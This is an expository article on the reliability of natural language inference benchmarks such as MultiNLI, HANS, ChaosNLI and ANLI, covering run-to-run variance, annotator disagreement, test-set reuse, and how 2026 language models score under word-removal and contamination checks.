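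McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. The resulting models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, every model got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong, though some of those 526 have doubtful gold labels.

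The same 100 models behaved very differently on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shared words instead of grammar. The table covers pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from the premise. Random guessing gets 50% on these pairs.

| HANS pairs where shared words mislead | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds together | 5% | 55% | 28% |
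| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive turned into active | 0% | 4% | 1% |

BERT's scores in the original HANS paper, 16% on all five kinds and 0% on swapped subjects and objects, are within these ranges, but another run of the same training could have given 55% and 66%. The paper's main conclusion still holds, since the average run was well below chance. A claim that a new model beats BERT on these pairs by 20 points would have little support if it rested on one run of each model.

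HANS already has 5,000 pairs of this type, enough for an interval of about 1.2 points either way around a score of 28%, but the standard deviation between training runs is 12 points. More test pairs would not reduce that variation. Averaging it out requires training the model repeatedly, with the spread reported alongside the mean.

The likely cause is that MultiNLI's training data contains few exceptions to the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the data equally well and that random details determine which one training reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that did well on these HANS pairs and runs that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them.

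Ordinary test scores can also vary between runs, especially with little training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller BERT and 2.24 for the larger. The study estimated that with an unlimited test set, these figures would fall to 0.21 and 2.08. A larger test set would therefore remove most of the variation for the smaller BERT, but some runs of the larger BERT produced worse models.

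A prompted language model isn't fine-tuned for each test, but its score still depends on choices such as the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that adding questions doesn't reduce this variation. The usual confidence interval shrinks as the test grows while the error from the prompt stays the same, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true value.

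On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. That 1.4-point spread is larger than the whole interval for a 10,000-pair test. The choice of questions still mattered far more than the prompt in that experiment, which used only 200 questions. It therefore makes sense to add questions first when a test is small, and to average over several prompts when it is large.

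Scores are noisier when a language model's words are sampled at random, because the same question can get a different answer each time. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging, or using the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and more repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds in total.

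### Tuning against the same test set

All of this assumes that nobody chose the model by its test score, but researchers have tried thousands of models on the same few test sets.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains why reusing a test set could be a serious problem. If researchers choose *k* models without looking at the test set, the largest error among their scores grows only like √(log k / n), where *n* is the number of test items. If they choose each new model in light of earlier scores, the error can grow like √(k/n). For example, suppose someone tests 1,000 programs that guess at random, keeps those that happen to beat chance, and has them vote on each answer. The vote will score well on that test set but at chance on any other. For 10,000 test items and 1,000 models, the two formulas give errors of about 3 and 32 percentage points,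 leaving out constant factors.

MultiNLI is partly protected because its organisers keep the test labels private and score submissions through Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. But submitting to Kaggle is inconvenient, so many researchers report scores on the public development sets instead. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), for example, used the matched development set both to select models and to report their accuracy.

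The best evidence on how much harm reusing a test set does comes from other tasks. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, closely followed the original procedure to collect a new test set for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They ran over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions, and the average difference between old and new scores was only 1.5 points. The newest models did not show the largest drops, which would be expected if years of competition had tuned models to the old questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how models also kept almost the same ranking on new images for ImageNet, a heavily used set of labelled photographs, and on the private data of Kaggle contests.

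One reason may be that researchers mostly try models that resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models make similar errors, so another similar model is less likely to score higher by luck than a completely new one. Fine-tuned BERTs agree on an even larger share of MultiNLI examples, so the same argument should apply there, though a new MultiNLI test set would be better evidence.

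Changing the kind of text lowered scores far more than reusing the test set did. Miller and colleagues also wrote SQuAD-style questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and the models' scores fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively. Human scores fell by at most 3 points.

Small development sets are a greater worry. Suppose 20 training runs all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a researcher reports the best of them on RTE's 277 development pairs. If the runs' errors were independent, that score would be about 4 points too high on average. On MultiNLI's 9,815 matched development pairs, it would be less than 1 point too high. Real runs share many of their mistakes, which makes both figures smaller. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of automatic searches for good training settings, the final choice did worse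 on new data than a setting the search had already tried. This was much less of a problem when the search scored each setting on several different splits of the data instead of a single held-out set.

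## Do people agree on the right labels?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of test pairs, but not for errors in the gold labels. People often disagree about the labels in inference datasets, and dataset builders handled this in two ways.

The PASCAL organisers removed the disputed pairs. In 2005 a second judge labelled every pair without seeing where it came from, and the organisers discarded the roughly 20% on which the two judges disagreed. One organiser then read the remaining pairs and cut another 13% of the original examples because they might be controversial. This removed about a third of the roughly 2,000 original pairs, and the organisers published the remaining 1,367. After this filtering, three other teams labelled some or all of the data themselves and matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of pairs.

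SNLI and MultiNLI used the label chosen by a majority of five people, the writer and four checkers. If they split three to two, the pair still stayed in the test set and counted as much as a unanimous one.

| | RTE-1 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelling each checked pair | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs on which all of them agreed | about 80% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | | 89.0% | 88.7% |
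| Gold labels that match the writer's label | | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Pairs removed or left without a gold label | about 33% | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The 89% figure overstates how well annotators agree, because each person's vote helps to choose the gold label. If five people picked one of the three labels at random, three or more would agree on 63% of the pairs, and on those pairs 65% of the individual labels would match the majority. Someone who had no part in the vote would match the gold label less than 89% of the time.

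The writers' labels matter most for training, because nobody checked most of SNLI's training pairs or any of MultiNLI's. Among the pairs that were checked, no majority chose the writer's label for 8.8% of them in SNLI and 7.4% in MultiNLI, so a similar share of the training labels are probably not what most people would choose.

### Kappa

Raw agreement is hard to compare across datasets, because people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

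κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In RTE-1, about half the pairs were True and half were False, so two judges guessing at random would agree about half the time. With 80% agreement, κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement was 60% of the way from chance to perfect, which the organisers called moderate.

Bowman and colleagues reported 0.70 for SNLI using Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two judges. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so Pₒ = 1/3 + 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.80. Two SNLI annotators agreed about as often as the two PASCAL judges had, but their kappa is higher because chance agreement is less likely with three labels. Williams and colleagues give no kappa for MultiNLI, but its other figures are nearly the same as SNLI's.

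Agreement in SNLI varied by label, with a kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Neutral lies between the other two, so an annotator who reads slightly more or less into the premise may choose a different label. One SNLI premise has a smiling woman in a costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis has a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Researchers also don't always define neutral the same way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes neutral pairs as unrelated, but the two costume sentences are closely related, and the premise doesn't specify the kind of costume.

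### Is the question well defined?

Some linguists thought the PASCAL task itself invited disagreement. In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that its definition of entailment needed to be more precise and to limit how much world knowledge could count. They also wanted separate categories for what a sentence strictly entails and what it only suggests (an implicature). For instance, "Some students came" suggests that not all of them did, but a speaker can add "in fact, all came" without contradicting it.

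Christopher Manning, later one of SNLI's creators, replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to people without training, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), describe a choice between a precise task that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. They note that the field never formally settled the question but moved towards Manning's position, as the light instructions for SNLI and MultiNLI show. The PASCAL organisers had said that their definition was not mature and would probably change.

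In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), Korman, Mack and colleagues tried to find a definition that would survive counterexamples. Strict logic fails because a self-contradictory text entails everything. A text that both asserted and denied that Oswego is New York's capital would entail that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Logicians can rule this out by requiring that the proof use the text, but a few axioms would still entail every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. If a text instead entails whatever a person who believes it must also believe, then "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail that there are Algerians in France, because a reader might think Paris is in Italy.

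The PASCAL definition handles all these cases. Under it, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is probably true. This also covers implicatures, such as inferring from "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" that some died. But it also allows inferences that don't depend on what the text states. For example, anybody who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now". Korman and colleagues therefore proposed that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the text states.

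The PASCAL definition is about what readers typically infer, so a poll of readers comes close to settling what a text entails. Because the revised definition requires the inference to be "justified", most readers could be wrong, and a majority vote is only evidence for the right label.

### Fifty people with a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is just noise. They took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including RTE-2, SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 workers. Each worker moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

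If a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single hump around that answer, whereas two ways of understanding the pair should produce two humps. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the held-back ratings, so a second curve fitted to a few odd ratings would not improve the prediction.

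For most pairs, the ratings had a single peak. About 20% had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and a third peak was rare. In one pair with two peaks, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about how far "confess that" commits a reader to believing the confession. More ratings would not resolve these disagreements, and averaging the ratings would give an answer that few people had chosen.

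In an exploratory part of the study, a paragraph of context did not bring people's ratings closer together. The researchers were testing whether people disagree because single sentences leave out details, which readers fill in differently. They made new pairs by swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence, and showed people only the two words, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph with the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Readers may have been more careless with long texts, but carelessness would scatter the ratings without sorting people into two groups. The advantage of the several-hump model over the single curve rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, and was 0.22 for paragraphs.

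They also cut the slider into three equal parts to get ordinary labels. The new majority label matched the published one on 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. With 100 pairs from each dataset, both figures have a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the cut-off points were arbitrary. The pairs also came from the training sets, where the writer alone chose most labels, so agreement should be higher on the test sets.

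### A hundred labels for each disputed pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels but collected 100 of them for each pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers pairs from the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI on which the original vote was only three to two. (It also includes 1,532 items from a different task, choosing the likelier explanation of a story.)

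The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not treat it as a sign of careless work. Instead, they tested workers on pairs for which over 95% of 50 people had given the same answer. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five such pairs. A tenth of the later questions were hidden checks of the same kind, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
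|---|---|---|
| Disputed pairs relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Changed pairs as a share of the whole development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |

Some of the original labels clearly depended on which five people happened to vote. One SNLI premise has a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. On other pairs, the new workers were also divided. One premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty workers chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

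A vote of five people is unreliable even when the population has a clear preference. If 60% of people would call a pair an entailment and 40% would call it neutral, a majority of five randomly chosen people will pick neutral 32% of the time. With 100 people, neutral wins only about 2% of the time. A larger vote therefore corrects most of these errors, but it can't give a meaningful gold label to the parachute pair.

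A model that always gave the answer most of the 100 people chose would score at most about 95% on MultiNLI's matched development set and 96% on SNLI's, because the official labels sometimes differ from that answer. Its score would probably be lower, since nobody relabelled the four-to-one pairs and some of those labels must be wrong too. T5's 92.2% on MultiNLI's matched test set is already close to this limit. A model could exceed the limit by learning the original workers' habits and repeating their mistakes, but a higher score gained that way would be a poor reason to prefer it.

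A second group of 100 people relabelled 200 of the disputed pairs from each dataset. Their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MultiNLI pairs, but matched the official label on only 77.5% and 66%, respectively. So even the majority label from 100 people is somewhat unstable for disputed MultiNLI pairs, and strong models make most of their shared errors on disputed pairs.

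Labels are much more reliable for pairs on which all five original annotators agreed. In a pilot with 100 such pairs from SNLI, the average entropy of 50 new labels per pair was 0.31 bits, about that of a 94-to-6 split. For the disputed SNLI pairs it was 0.80 bits, about that of a 76-to-24 split.

### Mistakes and real differences

A minority label can be a reasonable reading or a mistake, and counting votes isn't enough to tell which. To separate the two, *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four people, students of computational linguistics and one of the researchers, label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and write a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A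 label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it.

In one example, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint (an advertising insert) because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit, and both kept that label. A third chose entailment, with "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" as the reason, but all four later rejected that. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise gives the price in cents, not dollars. Two of the others accepted this reason, but the fourth annotator withdrew the label.

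In 188 of the 500 pairs, an annotator took back something they had written. The average number of different labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per person, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28 labels.

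The definition of an error is open to question because annotators saw each other's reasons before judging their own. Some may have been persuaded to drop a defensible reading, as perhaps happened with the preprints. The 500 pairs were also all disputed, so they can't be used to estimate how common errors are in MultiNLI as a whole. Still, the study shows that some minority labels are mistakes and others are legitimate opinions.

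The researchers then tried to find the errors automatically. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and they scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100 if all the real errors come first.

| Ranked by | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| How a small model's predictions changed during training (best method) | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's rating of the written reasons | 31.3 |
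| Fewest votes among ChaosNLI's 100 workers | 32.5 |
| Fewest votes among the four annotators | 40.8 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three annotators | 46.5 |

Four trained annotators were better at finding errors than 100 crowd workers. Nobody came close to a perfect ranking, so a dataset builder who deletes rare labels will delete some correct ones.

### Why annotators differ

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes into ten types under three headings: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotator behaviour. The first heading includes implicatures, inferences that are probable but not certain, and loosely related words. For example, people differ on whether technological advances imply advances in electronics.

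How to reduce disagreement depends on its cause. Better instructions can tell annotators whether to assume that two sentences about sinking boats describe the same boat, and training and checks can reduce carelessness. But "technological" will stay as vague as it is in ordinary English unless the guidelines define it more precisely, as Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch might have preferred.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats a label as a measurement that may contain several kinds of error, and applies this idea to VariErr. Because the same four people labelled and then judged the same pairs, a statistical model can separate the difficulty of a pair from consistent differences between annotators, such as one person's tendency to read more strictly. A majority vote mixes the two. With only four annotators, though, any estimate of how people in general differ will be rough.

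### Should a model predict the spread?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that researchers should test models on the full distribution of human answers instead of a single label. A model already gives a probability for each label, but their test of BERT suggested that a probability of 0.7 for entailment does not mean that about 70% of people would choose it. Even on pairs where BERT's top label was the one people favoured, its probabilities were much further from the human ratings than chance variation would explain. On SNLI it usually put nearly all the probability on one label.

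Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured the gap on ChaosNLI with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For human shares *p* and model probabilities *q*, with *m* as their average, it is:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical. For the parachute pair, the human shares are 0.5 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A model that is certain of entailment has a distance of 0.46 from these shares (with natural logarithms), while one that gives every label a third has a distance of 0.36. The confident model is scored as correct, since the official label is entailment, but its distribution is further from the human one.

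| Compared with the 100 human labels | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Another 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Best of nine fine-tuned models | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| One third for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |

On MultiNLI's disputed pairs, none of the nine models matched the human label shares better than an equal split between the labels. The larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were slightly further from the human shares than the smaller ones, although they were more accurate. This is unsurprising, since they were trained to give a single label high probability. The result doesn't show that a model trained on many labels per pair would also fail, and confident predictions do worst on ChaosNLI's disputed pairs.

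It is still reasonable to discard disputed pairs, because a test is easier to interpret if a wrong answer is clearly wrong. The PASCAL organisers also wanted judgments that different research groups would accept. But the pairs they removed tended to be borderline cases, which programs that answer questions or check summaries will meet in use. A test without such cases doesn't show how a program will handle them.

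*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that assuming a single true label defeats the task's original purpose of modeling what a reasonable and informed reader would infer. It says that systems should detect when a pair is ambiguous and why, not just predict how many people choose each label. A 50-50 split, for example, could mean that a word has two senses or that half the annotators misread the sentence.

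Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue for keeping the spread of annotators' judgments because the people who use a model's output should decide how to handle uncertainty. A program that checks medical summaries might flag any claim that a tenth of readers would doubt, while a search engine could accept a claim that only a bare majority would believe.

The main obstacle to collecting many labels per pair is money. ChaosNLI's workers earned up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels cost up to $5 a pair. At that rate, relabelling MultiNLI's 20,000 test pairs would cost about $100,000, and relabelling its training set would cost nearly $2 million. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also doubted that training on full label distributions is the right way to learn them, since people learn to judge what follows from a sentence without hearing dozens of others respond to it.

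## What do these datasets measure in the language models of 2026?

Even with solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about 40% in 2020 on the third round of ANLI, where guessing gets 33%. After that, developers of large language models mostly stopped reporting inference scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) states that no release paper for a large language model except GPT-3's had included an inference benchmark. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model did report ANLI, so this is slightly too strong, but MultiNLI had clearly dropped out of the usual results tables.

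To find out whether the datasets were still useful, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning. Three were versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and three were from Mistral. Each question had lettered answers, and the letter to which a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. With no solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example raised their scores a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models then scored 80% to 90% on some of the datasets, but none scored above 70% on the third round of ANLI.

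Larger models beat smaller ones in both families, so scores on the datasets could still be used to distinguish models. This is still true of ANLI. In 2026, Perez and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on ANLI's third round, with no examples in the prompt. The smaller models had F-measures of 45.5 to 47.0, and the larger ones 60.0 to 61.5.

Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two models on 2 trillion tokens, which let them check for contamination, the presence of test items in the pretraining text. For each test item, they measured how much of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in that text. Accuracy on the items with little overlap was almost the same as on the whole test, which suggests that memorised items had not inflated the scores. This evidence comes mainly from the larger model, because the smaller one never scored above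 chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, which left no inflation to detect.

Next they read 40 of the largest Llama's predictions on MultiNLI, concentrating on its errors, and found some room for interpretation in every pair. In one, the premise says that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral", as did 31 of 100 people in ChaosNLI. In another, the model's answer was marked wrong, but 66 of 100 people chose it too. The printed examples come from ChaosNLI's disputed pairs, where disagreement is expected, and the model's errors on less disputed pairs may be clearer mistakes.

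### Scores in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) give the fullest recent set of scores in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. They tested eight language models without giving them solved examples and compared them with a conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa. The language models had to answer without reasoning first, except for Grok 4.7, which always reasons. The MultiNLI scores are for the matched development set or a sample of it, the RTE scores are for GLUE's development set, and the ANLI scores are averages over the three test sets.

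| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
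| Grok 4.7 (400 items per task) | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |

None of the prompted models reached the 92% that people and a fine-tuned T5 had scored on MultiNLI years earlier. The ranking on MultiNLI is a poor guide to general ability. A base model with 7 billion weights beat GPT-4o by 7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by almost 15, but finished last on ANLI. Part of the reason is that some models give one label too often. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 63% of the MultiNLI pairs, although the three labels are about equally common.

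Another possible reason is that some models were instruction-tuned partly on MultiNLI's training pairs, as Flan-T5 was. This would be ordinary training, not contamination.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tests 32 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, though not the strongest available in December 2026. Li and colleagues gave them 1,000 pairs from each part of ChaosNLI, spread evenly from low to high human disagreement, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common of the 100 human labels. A majority vote of the five most accurate models got 73.3% on the MultiNLI pairs and 86.9% on the SNLI pairs.

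In 2024, the largest Llama scored 69.7% and 67.3% on roughly the same material. The best models have therefore improved a lot on SNLI's disputed pairs and only slightly on MultiNLI's. They may have little room left to improve, since two groups of 100 people don't always choose the same majority label for such pairs. The shares of people choosing each label in Li and colleagues' sample imply that two people picked at random would agree on about 55% of the MultiNLI pairs and 66% of the SNLI pairs.

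They also measured how well the 32 models together reproduce the spread of human opinion. If you ask a few random people to label each pair, the shares of their answers will differ from the shares among all 100 people, and the difference shrinks as you ask more people. The models' combined answers were as far from the human shares as the answers of 2.3 random people on MultiNLI and 3.8 on SNLI. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since these figures are projected to level off at 2.4 and 4.0. The models mostly agree with one another, even on pairs where people disagree.

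### Taking out the nouns

Because a high score doesn't show how a model got it, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed words that a human reader needs and measured how accurate the models remained. Without nouns, the premise "The ferry to the island left forty minutes late because of fog" becomes "The to the left forty late because of", and the hypothesis "The ferry did not leave" becomes "The did not leave". In earlier experiments, human readers had found many pairs like this difficult or impossible to label.

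Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare, because models start from different scores and tasks have different levels of chance. The researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean and s_damaged are the scores on the original and damaged pairs, and *c* is the score for guessing. RoBERTa's score on MultiNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when the nouns were removed. Chance is 33.3%, so the score fell from 54.5 to 39.5 points above chance, and R is 72%. On RTE the score fell by about the same amount, from 70.8% to 54.0%, but RTE has two labels and chance is 50%, so R is only 19%.

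Removing words can also push a model towards one answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96% of the MultiNLI pairs without nouns. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs before picking the label with the highest score. If removing words raises the score for "neutral" by the same amount on every pair, the subtraction cancels the increase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't return label scores, so their figures use raw accuracy and are probably too low.

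Every system that answered directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI, although the larger one is much better at ANLI on intact sentences.

The researchers tried 19 kinds of damage in all. The table shows R for two of the models.

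| What the model sees | Qwen3.8-27B, MultiNLI | Qwen3.8-27B, ANLI | GPT-4o, MultiNLI | GPT-4o, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nouns | 63% | 29% | 56% | 26% |
| No verbs | 74% | 60% | 71% | 64% |
| Words in random order | 46% | 15% | 46% | 26% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 34% | 17% | 31% | 25% |
| Hypothesis only | 27% | 15% | 26% | 37% |

On MultiNLI, both models did better when all nouns were removed than when only nouns and verbs were kept. Keeping only nouns and verbs also removes giveaways such as "not" and "never".

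The last row is less favorable to ANLI. Without the premise, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer each kept more of their performance on ANLI than on MultiNLI. ANLI's writers also left some cues to the label in their hypotheses, and many of the hypotheses are about people and works with Wikipedia articles, so a model may sometimes be able to answer from what it learned in training.

Knowledge can have this effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the same kind of experiment on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering test. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, but language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance (measured by AUC) without the evidence passages. Good performance on incomplete inputs therefore shows only that the missing words weren't necessary, not that the model is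 using annotation artifacts.

### Memory or cues?

A model might still do well on MultiNLI with the nouns removed because it has memorised the test, which has been on the web since 2017. It might also be using cues in the remaining words. If it memorised the test, its accuracy should fall least on items that were in its training text. If it relies on cues, its accuracy should fall least on items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and that advantage should disappear when the cue words are also removed.

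Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memory in three ways:

- They hid one word of an item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. When the word didn't appear elsewhere in the item, the model recovered it 29% of the time on MultiNLI and 27% to 34% on the rounds of ANLI, so MultiNLI doesn't stand out.
- They checked how probable a model finds the least likely tokens in an item, since a model tends to find even odd words probable in text it has seen. The larger OLMo seemed most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI, and Qwen showed no such pattern.
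- They searched the public pretraining text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the models they tested, for sequences of 13 words from the items. It contained the premises of about 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first two rounds, compared with 21% in MultiNLI. Long hypotheses, which the dataset's own writers made up, turned up only 1% to 4% of the time.

The pretraining text contained far more of ANLI's premises than of MultiNLI's, yet the models held up much worse on ANLI, the opposite of what we would expect if they were relying on memory. In 80 comparisons between items whose premises were in the text and items whose premises weren't, 7 differences were significant, some in each direction. About four would be expected by chance.

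These checks find only exact copies, so they would miss a reworded or reformatted version of the dataset. The search covers OLMo 2's text but not all of OLMo 3's. Nobody outside the companies can search the other models' training data.

There is good evidence that some models use cues, and none for others. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone and split MultiNLI into the items it got right and those it got wrong. The larger OLMo lost less on the items the classifier got right, by 7.5 points when the nouns were removed and by 18.1 points when the premise was removed. It lost more on those items when only nouns and verbs were left. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, but Muse Glimmer showed it under only two kinds of damage, and the four models run by other companies mostly didn't show it. Those four might rely on cues that involve both sentences,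 such as shared words.

### Pairs that no model had seen

New pairs offer a cleaner test, because no model can have memorised them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that overlapped with OLMo 2's pretraining text. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the eight models, wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and were given some of its training pairs. For the cue-free style, they were told to avoid the best-known cues to the label, such as negation in contradictions.

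Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody had flagged a problem. That left 168 pairs in the MultiNLI style, 148 cue-free pairs, and 52 that paired the first version of a sentence in a new Wikipedia article with its current version. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI got 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs right and 41.9% of the cue-free pairs.

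The models scored between 93% and 100% on both styles when the sentences were intact. The table shows how much above-chance performance they kept when words were missing. Grok was not tested on the last kind of damage.

| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
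| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | | |

On the MultiNLI style, all eight models kept more of their performance when the nouns were removed, and all seven tested with only nouns and verbs kept less. This is strong evidence that cues can produce the MultiNLI pattern even if the models haven't memorized the test.

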